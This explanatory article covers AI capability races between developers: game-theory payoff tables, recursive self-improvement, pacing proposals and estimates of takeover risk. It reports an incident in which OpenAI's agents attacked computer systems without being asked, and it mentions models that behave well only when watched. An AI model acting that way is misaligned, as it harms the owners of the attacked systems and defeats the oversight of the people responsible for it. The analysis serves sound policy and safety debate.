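# AI capability races: whether competition between developers accelerates AI, and whether each model generation builds the next

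## What an AI capability race is and who is in it

An AI capability race is a competition in which each developer's pace depends on where its rivals stand, because being first is worth much more than being second. The developers are companies that build large AI models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text and other data instead of following rules that engineers wrote. OpenAI brought such models to the general public with the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Four years later, the strongest models prove mathematical theorems and find flaws in software faster than people can.

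OpenAI aims to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Others talk of superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly everything. Nobody knows quite what would count as reaching either goal, so in practice the developers watch each other's latest models.

Ordinary market competition also makes companies hurry, but the runner-up usually does well, and much of the AI business still fits that description. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put the annualised revenue of Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, at $81 billion in November, with OpenAI heading for about $70 billion. Both charged the same list price for their top models. On those figures, second place is very lucrative. The contest would become a race if the first company to reach some future level of capability gained a lead nobody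 else could close, perhaps because it could set its model to work on the successor. That level may never come, but belief in it may matter as much as the fact, because a company that believes in such a prize will hurry just as hard whether or not it exists.

An AI capability race differs from a military arms race, which is a contest between states for superior armed forces, like the British and German battleship-building that ran until 1914. A battleship is worth having mainly because the other side has fewer, whereas an AI model is useful to the hospital or bank that rents it whichever company is ahead. Companies, not defence ministries, mostly decide how fast to build the next model. Governments do talk about AI in arms-race terms, and the United States and China are rivals in AI, as the firms are. But if OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to slow down, the pressure between them would ease while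 the pressure between Washington and Beijing would remain.

### Four separate claims

People who worry about an AI race often run four claims together:

1. Rivalry speeds up progress. Developers who fear a competitor spend more and release sooner than they otherwise would, as Google is said to have done with its Gemini models after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023.
2. Each model generation helps to build the next, for instance by writing code, running experiments or producing training data.
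3. Rivalry and this help form a loop that feeds itself. Better models speed up research, faster research tightens the race, and a tighter race pushes developers to hand more of the research to models.
4. The result is harmful, whether through accidents, misuse or loss of human control over the systems.

A reader may accept any of these claims without the others. Competition arguably sped up the development of battleships (claim 1), even though battleships were not used to design their successors. A monopolist could also use each AI model to help build the next (claim 2). Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported OpenAI's announcement that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". This is evidence for claim 2, but it doesn't show whether a company without competitors would have taken longer to get there.

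Claim 3 is the least independent, since a loop made of rivalry and AI help needs at least a little of each. But someone may think both effects are small within a single model generation and still expect them to compound over ten. Someone else may fully accept claims 1 and 2 but deny the loop because they think chips, electricity or the growing difficulty of finding new ideas hold the pace down. Claim 4 depends even less on the others, since a slow race could do great harm if it made developers careless, and a very fast one could be welcome if it brought cures for diseases and no disasters.

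### How developers make a model generation

A model generation is a developer's new main model, clearly more capable than the one it replaces. Deciding what counts as clearly more capable takes judgement, and version numbers are a poor guide. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, gained five points over GPT-6 Astra on one widely used overall index but none on the same tester's coding index. Whether it counts as a new generation depends on what the term is being used for.

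The work starts with research. Staff try out ideas such as a different network design, a better mix of data, or a new way of giving rewards. They test these on small models, where a failed experiment uses little computing power, and keep the ideas whose benefits seem likely to hold at full size.

Pretraining comes next, and is the first and largest training stage. The model predicts the next word or piece of a word in a text, and its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) are adjusted to make the right answer more probable next time. If the model gave the true next word a probability of *p*, its penalty is −log *p*. The average penalty over a long text is the model's log-perplexity, and lower is better. According to Parekh's reading of an OpenAI chart, log-perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 in 2022 to 0.91 for GPT-4, barely changed from late 2023 through 2025,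 and then fell to 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra in 2026. Each company computes it on its own data, so figures from different companies cannot be compared. Log-perplexity also doesn't measure how much a model improves by reasoning at length before it answers.

A newly pretrained model is good at continuing text but unreliable at doing what a user asks. Post-training makes it more reliable. The developer shows the model examples of good responses, then has it attempt tasks and rewards successful attempts, such as code that passes its tests, a correct solution, or an answer that human raters prefer. A developer can repeat post-training on the same pretrained model and sell the result as a new version, which is one reason new versions come out so often.

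Staff, and sometimes outsiders, then test what the model can do, including things the developer doesn't want it to do, such as helping with cyberattacks. Finally, the developer releases the model, usually as a paid service running on machines it controls. The delay before release matters for claim 2 because the company can use the new model in its own research before customers get it. OpenAI's unreleased models are ahead of its products. Parekh puts one at about 0.73 on the log-perplexity scale, lower than any model on sale. According to Axios, OpenAI revealed days after launching GPT-6 Astra that a stronger unreleased model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

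Each of these steps uses compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that developers need to train, test and run AI models. The usual measure of training compute is the number of arithmetic operations. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations and GPT-5 about 6.6 × 10²⁵, roughly three times as many. Its estimate for Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's xAI, is 5 × 10²⁶. Epoch labels its GPT-5 and Grok 4 figures speculative.

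Training with more compute generally produces a better model, but the amount needed to reach a given capability keeps falling. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, was trained with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, little more than a quarter of GPT-4's total. It scored 148 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number, while the original GPT-4 scored 126. Most of the difference presumably comes from better data and three years of compute multipliers, the researchers' term for advances that give the same capability with less training compute.

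Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that the computing capacity of AI chips added each quarter doubles about every nine months, and that 72% of the capacity added worldwide since 2022 has gone to the United States, compared with about 10% to China.

### Who the frontier developers are

A frontier developer is a company whose best model is at or near the highest capability reached so far. In early December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google clearly qualify. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra share the top of Epoch's index, at about 174. Fable 5.2 also ranks first, with a score of 65, on a nine-test index from the testing company Artificial Analysis (*Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second on its release in mid-November, ahead of Google's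 Gemini 4 Carbon at 60.

Meta, with its Muse models, and SpaceXAI, which now makes Grok, are close enough to the leaders that whether they count among them depends on the measure. The order at the top also depends on the measure. The website Arena ranks models by asking users to vote between two anonymous answers. In its ranking for 16–22 November, Google held the first three places, Meta's Muse Wonder came fourth and Fable 5.2 seventh, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology site's weekly summary. These votes measure what people like to read, not the ability to finish a hard piece of work, and several of the gaps were too small to mean much.

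The companies' positions also change quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Google seventh on 4 September, behind Meta, SpaceXAI and two Chinese developers, Moonshot and Z.AI. Eleven weeks later, only Anthropic and OpenAI had a model above Google's best. This is hard to reconcile with one company pulling steadily away from the rest, at least among models the public can see.

Being at the frontier is relative, and even a frontier model may fall short of a given job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

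Open-weight models are close behind the leaders. Their developers publish the weights, so anyone with the hardware can run and alter them. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap as the number of days since a public proprietary model first matched an open-weight model's score. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag had been only 64 days when its weights came out a month earlier, because the lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model.

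Other measures put open-weight models further behind. Epoch found an average lag of four months over the first part of 2026. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimates a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity. When Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its index in October so that 60% of it rested on private test sets or held-out answers, the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. One likely reason is that public test questions end up in training data, or that developers tune their models to tests they know. But Artificial Analysis changed several tests at once, so it is unclear how much of the increase is due to secrecy alone. A fair range for the lag between released models is three to seven months, and the leaders' unreleased models are further ahead.

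### Two payoff tables

Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has a standard way to explain why a developer that would rather go slowly might go fast. Two developers, A and B, must each choose a pace without knowing what the other will choose. The numbers are invented payoffs, which represent how good each developer considers the outcome, taking safety and profit together. Each cell lists A's payoff first.

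| The big prize | B goes slowly | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes slowly** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A goes fast** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If developer B goes slowly, developer A gets 3 by going slowly and 4 by going fast. If B goes fast, A gets 1 by going slowly and 2 by going fast. A therefore does better by going fast whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both go fast and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had gone slowly. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it arises here even though neither developer is reckless or misinformed. A promise to slow down doesn't solve it, because each developer does best by breaking the promise whether or not the other keeps it.

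Suppose that a developer racing ahead alone runs a real risk of a disaster that would hurt everyone, including the winner, and that this lowers the value of winning from 4 to 2.5 while the other values stay the same.

| The spoiled prize | B goes slowly | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes slowly** | 3, 3 | 1, 2.5 |
| **A goes fast** | 2.5, 1 | 2, 2 |

A's best choice now depends on what B does. If B goes slowly, A prefers to go slowly too, because it gets 3 instead of 2.5. If B goes fast, A still prefers to go fast, because it gets 2 instead of 1. Both "slow, slow" and "fast, fast" are therefore stable, since neither developer gains by switching alone.

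When the prize is spoiled, A's better choice depends on how likely it thinks B is to go slowly. Call that probability *q*. Going slowly is then worth 3*q* + 1(1 − *q*) = 1 + 2*q* to A on average, and going fast is worth 2.5*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 + 0.5*q*. Going slowly is better only when *q* is above two-thirds, so a developer that thinks its rival is as likely as not to hold back should still race. With the big prize, going slowly is worth 1 + 2*q* and going fast is worth 2 + 2*q*, so going fast is better however much A trusts B.

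A shared disaster should lower more than one payoff, including the 2 that each developer gets when both race and the 1 that goes to a developer left behind. This can matter a lot. If racing alongside B were so dangerous that A would prefer to be left behind, A should go slowly whatever B did, and there would be no dilemma. If both payoffs fell by the same amount, A's best reply to a fast rival would still be to race.

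Real developers also have more than two speeds to choose from, face more than one rival and move more than once, and formal models of pacing (deliberately advancing more slowly than one could) are designed to account for this. Still, much of the dispute about AI races is over which of these tables is correct. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, told reporters that America cannot pause because China won't, and that if China pulled ahead "then nothing else matters". His argument fits the big-prize table, with countries in place of companies. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who understands the stakes, which is much closer to the spoiled-prize table.

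The race can continue even if the two sides disagree about the prize. If B is convinced the prize is big, B will go fast whatever A does. If A believes the prize is spoiled but knows what B thinks, A does best to go fast too.

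## The case that the race feeds itself and is dangerous

People with the most alarmed view of AI competition accept all four claims: rivalry speeds up AI, models help build their successors, the two form a feedback loop, and the loop ends badly. They think sensible people, each responding to the others, could cause a disaster that all of them want to avoid. The argument has five premises, and each can be tested separately.

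| Premise | Question that tests it |
|---|---|
| Being first to build highly capable AI is worth a great deal. | Will the speed-up from AI's help compound, and will the leader keep it? |
| So each developer goes as fast as its rivals force it to. | Does rivalry make AI progress faster? |
| Each model speeds up work on the next. | What does each generation pass to the next, and has AI's help sped up progress so far? |
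| So capability outruns the work of making it safe. | Does racing make developers less careful? |
| Everyone bears a disaster that one developer causes. | Can competing developers slow down together? |

### How the argument works

Suppose a company has a model that does AI research as well as its best staff. It can set thousands of copies to work on the next model, day and night, while a rival three months behind still depends on people. If the copies are good enough, the lead grows and the rival may never catch up. No company can be sure this will happen, but none wants to be the one left behind. Governments may think they have even more to gain. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) discusses the belief that the first country to build AGI could dominate the world, and quotes President Trump: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" It adds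 that China doesn't yet seem intent on racing to superintelligence, so American talk of a race could help start one.

A company that believes in the rewards of being first will count every delay against its lead. An extra month of safety tests uses up a third of a three-month lead and more than all of a three-week lead. How cautious a developer thinks it can be therefore depends largely on how close its nearest rival is.

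The loop comes from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors, which then do the same. This might be a problem for safety. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that one generation takes six months to build and each generation's help cuts the time to build the next by a fifth. The first five generations would take 6, 4.8, 3.8, 3.1 and 2.5 months, and the sixth just under two. After about 20 months, a company that needs two months to test a model properly would have the next model ready before it had finished testing the current one.

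AI can also speed up safety work, so the argument holds only if safety work speeds up less than capabilities work. There are reasons to expect this. A developer can quickly tell whether a change made a model better at mathematics, because answers are right or wrong. But a model that behaves well in a test may behave differently when it has real power, or may be behaving well only because it notices that it is being watched. Using a model to check its successor also helps only if the older model is trustworthy.

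In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, distinguishes three abilities: making new capabilities safe, judging how risky they are, and holding back when necessary. Of these, a race most directly damages the ability to hold back. Very fast progress would be tolerable if developers could make each new level of capability safe as quickly as they reached it, but in a well-known model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, racing teams skimp on that safety work.

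The last premise explains why a developer's self-interest doesn't restrain it enough. A company that goes too fast keeps the gains if things go well, but shares the loss with everyone else if they don't. The head of the company can't escape that loss, but a company that holds back alone gives up its whole chance of winning and removes only its own part of the danger.

Even if models gave no help in building their successors, competition could still be dangerous because it could make developers careless. Grey and Segerie (2025) hold roughly this more modest view in *The AI Risk Spectrum*. They treat race dynamics as a "risk amplifier" that pushes companies to release systems before testing them enough, which makes misuse and loss of control more likely, however fast AI is improving.

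### Amodei's two reasons for slowing down

Many people who hold some version of this view build AI for a living. In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI research. The think tank IFP identifies three claims in the letter: the companies are close to fully automating AI research, this would bring serious risks, and having the option to pace is a good way to deal with those risks. The official OpenAI and Anthropic accounts posted in support, as Fist and Khan note in *Should we pace AI self improvement*.

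In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for slowing down, partly because AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer. He attributed this mainly to models becoming better at building the next generation, a speed-up that Anthropic has tried to measure in its own work. He thinks AI could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it.

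The other reason was an incident in which a large group of OpenAI's agents, AI models that carry out long tasks on their own, attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, though they did little damage. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, a group of stronger agents behaving the same way could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This forecast assumes that agents will become much more capable in that time and that safety work will hardly improve their behaviour.

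Calls for a pause go back to 2023, and Amodei still thinks they "made little sense back then", because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently as agents or do much deception or hacking. Studying their alignment, meaning whether they pursue what people intend, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways worth studying, and Amodei believes an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk.

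Even if this reasoning is correct, it may be hardest to get anyone to agree to slow down when slowing down would help most. Slowing down would become useful only once models are capable enough to misbehave in ways researchers can learn from. At about that time, models could also speed up research, and the prize would look closest.

Amodei is also less hostile to competition than most people who share his worries. He says commercial incentives can cause a "race to the bottom", but Anthropic has responded by competing and trying to get companies to compete on safety as well. He thinks not building AI would also do harm, because sick people would go without cures and authoritarian governments might get the technology first.

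### A resignation and a public statement

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI. He accused both companies of racing to self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". His posts reached 100 million people, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI haven't grasped what is at stake. He thinks people at Anthropic have, but that "they believe no one else will act responsibly" and conclude that they must get there first. If he is right, good intentions can make the race worse, especially since several companies can believe this about each other at once. A company that thinks its rivals are reckless has more reason to win than one that only wants the money, because it believes losing would also leave the technology in worse hands.

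One former employee's impression is limited evidence of what his colleagues believe, but Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed part of it. Axios reported that he put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, and wrote that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He also said Anthropic was trying its best, so he agreed with Coxon about the danger but not clearly about the irresponsibility.

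On 18 November, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, outsiders made the charge more harshly in *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It says that Anthropic itself warns that self-improving AI might put too much power in a few hands or escape human control, "yet races to build it first". It also accuses Anthropic of quietly weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, a newsletter from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, say that the Center led the statement and that more than 1,000 people have signed it.

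The number of signatures is weak evidence of how many people accept the five premises. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants AI development to stop, signed the statement. So did Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development, and Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded Anthropic's rival xAI. Someone could sign because they dislike Anthropic's lobbying, or because they think its warnings are a sales pitch.

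A developer can consistently warn against a race while taking part in it, because in both the big-prize and the spoiled-prize tables, a developer that expects its rival to go fast does best to go fast too. The charge of inconsistency is more serious if Anthropic's own speed makes other developers hurry, since the company would then be helping to create the situation it gives as its excuse.

### A worked example

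In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave an example of how dangerous a race could be. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) imagine three frontier companies going at full speed and taking 18 months to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. They put the chance of an irreversible AI takeover, in which people permanently lose control, at 75%. In a second scenario, the government caps the risk each company may run, as estimated by outside assessors. The chance of takeover falls to about 40%, and the United States stays ahead of China.

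Lifland and colleagues convert the 40% into an average hazard rate of roughly 1% per month for each company. A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. Three companies running for 18 months make 54 company-months. If each carries a 1% risk, the chance of avoiding a takeover throughout is 0.99⁵⁴, or about 58%, which leaves a 42% chance of takeover, close to the original 40%. By the same method, the 75% at full speed comes to about 2.5% per company per month.

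The total risk depends heavily on how long the run lasts. A regulated run would presumably be slower. If it took 30 months, a hazard rate of 1% would add up to a risk of about 60%, and the government would have to set the cap nearer 0.6% to bring the risk back to 40%. A slowdown therefore helps only if it lowers the hazard rate by enough to offset the extra time.

By the same calculation, if one of the three companies stopped and the others carried on as before, the full-speed risk would fall from 75% to about 60%. A company could accept every premise in the argument and still decide that this reduction was too small to justify leaving the race.

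All of these inputs are judgements rather than measurements. Lifland and colleagues call themselves "highly uncertain" about how fast AI would improve and how hard alignment is, and give the numbers "for the sake of example". There are no past cases from which to estimate a rate, because nobody has seen an AI takeover or a progression from automated coding to superhuman expertise. Hubinger's "greater than 10%" can't be used to check the 75%, because it covers a whole decade and counts only the case in which everyone dies. Even the capped risk would be far higher than other industries accept. Lifland and colleagues point out that American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

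### Pace, regulate or stop

People who accept most of this argument still disagree about what to do. Amodei wants to keep building, but slowly enough for safety work to keep up. He would start by placing outside evaluators inside each company. Anthropic has since delayed a training run. In a second essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". Eli Lifland (2026) quotes and rejects that passage in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible while trying hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would resume development, but no faster than needed to stay ahead.

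Amodei and Lifland disagree mostly about how long it will take to make AI safe. Amodei thinks a year or two could make a great difference, while Lifland thinks getting the risk very low would take many years. Lifland and colleagues estimate that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies halted. A slowdown in the United States alone might therefore provide nearly enough time if Amodei is right, but far too little if Lifland is.

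The AI Futures Project has published doubts about the regime in its own example. In August, Lifland and colleagues thought capping risk was probably the ideal form of regulation, though hard to carry out well. Three months later, on the group's blog, Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objected to a closely related scheme, in which a company must convince auditors that a model is safe before deploying it. Westover argues that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so auditors would probably end up approving what companies were already doing. If so, the fall from 75% to 40% can't be achieved for now, at least by that route.

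In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) instead propose limiting the share of compute that companies use to make models more capable. They estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would give about one more year, which they think most likely isn't enough to prevent a takeover. Coxon hopes American companies will agree to pace AI development, but thinks preventing a global race may require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

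Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks people worry far too much about regulating AI too heavily, because regulating it too little would do so much more harm. She compares those who fear that a stopped AI industry would never restart to someone on fire who won't let you put them out in case they never get warm again. The comparison works if AI development can be stopped everywhere, which people who want to keep competing doubt.

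## The case for continuing to compete

People who want developers to keep competing can accept that competition speeds up AI and that models help build their successors, but they deny that everyone would be better off going slowly. Some think the benefits are worth the danger. Others think a slowdown would give the lead to someone worse, or would itself be more dangerous than moving fast.

### The cost of delay

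In June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published the essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. Shin (2023) described its vision as a utopia of shared wealth and great productivity. According to SiliconANGLE's *Actually, AI will save the world, not destroy it* (2023), Andreessen expected AI to solve many of humanity's long-standing problems. If he is right, delay does harm that is easy to overlook, because nobody knows which cures they would otherwise have had. This harm is personal for Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

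Saving lives may justify much more risk than creating wealth does. Extra money means less to people who are already rich, while extinction would take away everything they have. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a planner who weighs faster growth against a risk of extinction. If each doubling of consumption adds less to well-being than the last, the planner accepts very little risk, however much AI speeds up growth. The Stanford economist Chad Jones reached a similar result, but he also found that people might accept more risk if AI helped them live longer, an exception described in the newsletter article *AI acceleration*.

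*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) calculates how much extinction risk people alive today could accept from superintelligence and still expect to live longer. Nick Bostrom is a philosopher who has spent much of his career warning about human extinction, including from AI. He now compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, since about 170,000 people die every day. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. He also assumes that superintelligence, if it goes well, would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone, life expectancy becomes (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 if *x* is below 97%. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 33%.

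People could wait while safety research lowers the risk. Suppose launching today carries a 20% risk and each year of research removes a tenth of the remaining risk. Waiting a year then lowers the risk from AI by about 2 percentage points. But about 2.5% of people die of ordinary causes in that year, and four-fifths of them would have survived the launch, so waiting also lowers the average chance of survival by about 2 points. The gain and loss nearly cancel, and the best delay is only about eight months. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give a best delay of 9.4 years if the starting risk is 50% and no delay if it is 5%.

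Some of these answers change sharply when one assumption changes. In Bostrom's basic model, launching at once is best if the starting risk is 50% and safety research removes only 1% of the remaining risk each year. If people also value each future year of life 3% less than the year before it, the best delay becomes 29 years.

Bostrom advises developers to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that they should get to AGI quickly, then perhaps pause before deploying it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI becomes possible, because researchers will then have the real system to study. With a 20% starting risk, the best pause in his main scenarios is between zero and 1.3 years. He thinks the least troublesome kind of pause is one where the leading developer spends its lead on extra precautions, but he notes that leads are now only a few months. His paper is therefore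 a better argument for speed than for a race, because a race might get developers to AGI quickly and then stop them from slowing down.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today, treats their well-being as nearly all they care about, and never asks whether they consent. Häggström would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone built superintelligence. Bostrom acknowledges leaving out future generations and says that other factors would matter in deciding what is best overall.

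Leaving out future generations makes the best delay much shorter. Suppose instead that all that matters is whether humanity survives, so the only downside of waiting is the chance that something other than AI destroys it first. Assume that this chance is 0.1% a year, an often-cited figure from the economist Nicholas Stern, and that a successful launch would eliminate it. With the same 20% starting risk and the same rate of safety progress, the best delay is then about 29 years instead of eight months. By then the risk from AI would be just under 1%. Slower safety progress would justify launching at a higher risk, because each year of waiting would reduce the risk less. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

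### Authoritarian rivals

If the United States slowed down and China didn't, the cures might still arrive on time, but China might have the most powerful AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. He concluded that democracies must build it first, with a large enough lead to allow some caution. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lists him and Andreessen among those who have argued that if one developer slows down, a rival will press ahead.

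Amodei argues that companies in democracies can safely slow down only as much as their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party allows. He thinks those projects would take the alignment risks that American companies are trying to avoid. He also fears that, even if nothing went wrong, the projects would let China dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. To protect the lead, he wants Washington to stop sales of powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

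Staying ahead of China limits how far American companies can slow down. With a lead of six months, they could spend nearly six months on safety and still be ahead. They also wouldn't need to race each other, since OpenAI and Anthropic could in principle agree on a common pace that preserved the lead. A race among American companies helps only if they would become complacent without it, or if they can't make such an agreement work.

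Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he thinks the claim that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger is "more asserted than demonstrated". One country could have the best model for mathematics while the other used AI in more factories, hospitals and government offices. A lead becomes dangerous when it lets one side do something specific that the other can't counter, such as launch cyberattacks that its rival can't detect or recover from. The advantage would also have to outlast the next model release and work at scale, which for drones requires minerals, factories and trained military units as well as software.

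Bauschard also finds a contradiction in Amodei's position. Amodei worries that AI may escape human control, but when he discusses China, he assumes that the most advanced AI would obey the Chinese state. Amodei could reply that both outcomes are possible and both are bad. Even so, the more likely AI is to escape everyone's control, the less it matters who builds it first.

Bauschard's objection is strongest against small leads. If AI's help with research could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one, that would answer his questions about how large and lasting the advantage is. But an overwhelming American lead might be dangerous too. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that Beijing might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort if it thought American companies were close to AGI. China's commerce ministry has already responded with hostility to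 Amodei's essay and the chip controls it proposes. The two governments can still cooperate on some things, and Amodei has welcomed steps towards a hotline between them for reporting AI incidents.

### The race to the top

Another reason to compete, according to Amodei (2026) in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, is that a successful company can change how its rivals behave, which he calls a "Race to the Top". Many of Anthropic's hires joined because of a responsible practice it was known for, and he asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down. Once a few people have done so, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

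Amodei says the phrase doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he acknowledges "a real tension". A leading company can do more to raise the others' standards, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall, and that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He is judging his own company, however, and nobody can observe how other developers would have behaved without it.

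In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, likes the hiring effect but thinks the overall bargain is poor. He argues that Anthropic makes other companies race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices, and he considers even the best current practices "woefully inadequate". He adds that a company can influence its rivals from second place. Amodei agrees, but thinks a company in second place has less influence. If it has only a little less, a company that mainly wanted to improve the industry could let another company lead.

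Competition for staff and customers also seems likely to spread some practices more easily than others. A rival can publish a risk report at little expense, and doing so may help it recruit. But if it holds back a finished model for three months, it loses three months of sales and may fall behind its competitors. So the race to the top may be least effective at getting companies to slow down, which Amodei now thinks they must do.

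Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should regulate itself at all. He shares Amodei's worry about a race to the bottom, but notes that Amodei's company is winning the current race and preparing to sell shares. In his view, regulation is what changes which uses of a technology are profitable.

### Several developers or one

If only one company or government had highly capable AI, it might be able to do whatever it liked. With several developers, customers can leave one they distrust, and rivals can expose its mistakes and use their own models for defence. Amodei thinks carefully built AI will be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. Andreessen wants the free market to decide AI's future (Andreessen and Casado, 2023, *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado*).

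A badly designed pause could concentrate power too. Bostrom worries that a pause with a national security exemption could move AI work from companies to the military, where there is less public oversight. Enforcing a worldwide ban might also require a powerful system of control that could remain after it was no longer needed.

However, each additional developer could also cause an accident. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, independently of the others. With one developer the total risk is 5%, and with five it is about 23%. If a lone developer also had a 20% chance of using its AI to seize power, its total risk would be 24%, and having five developers would be slightly safer. But if competition made each of the five careless enough to raise its risk to 8%, their total would be 34%. The argument for several developers therefore depends on how likely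 a monopolist is to abuse its power and how much competition reduces care.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that the risk from AGI depends on market structure and institutions as well as on the technology. Close competition can also rule out the kind of pause that Bostrom finds least troublesome, because no developer has much of a lead to use for it. Karpf calls the present arrangement, in which a handful of lightly regulated companies race for customers and investors, "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". But several companies could also compete under strict rules, which would be neither a monopoly nor a free-for-all.

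### How going faster could lower total risk

Speed might make a catastrophe less likely, whereas the arguments so far mostly treat it as a danger that some benefit might outweigh. The latest version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) concludes that the rate of technological growth that minimises existential risk "is typically positive and may easily be high". Existential risk here means the risk of human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. Philip Trammell is an economist, and Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote *Situational Awareness*.

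Their argument depends on the difference between state risk and transition risk. State risk is danger that accumulates for as long as systems of a given capability exist. If models can help people make a biological weapon, there is some chance of an attack every month until somebody develops a good defence. Transition risk comes from the step to a more capable system. For example, a new model might behave disastrously the first time anyone gives it real power.

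With pure state risk, the hazard rate *δ*(*A*) depends only on the level of technology, *A*. If technology advances at speed *v*, the time spent near any level is proportional to 1/*v*, so the total hazard *X* is the integral of *δ*(*A*)/*v* over all the levels that humanity passes through. The chance of survival is e^(−*X*). Doubling the speed halves the time spent at every level, and so halves *X*.

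Suppose humanity has to get through a dangerous period that lasts 10 years at the current speed and has a state risk of 1% a year. Then *X* is 0.1 and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 9.5%. At half the speed, the period lasts 20 years and the chance is 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 18.1%.

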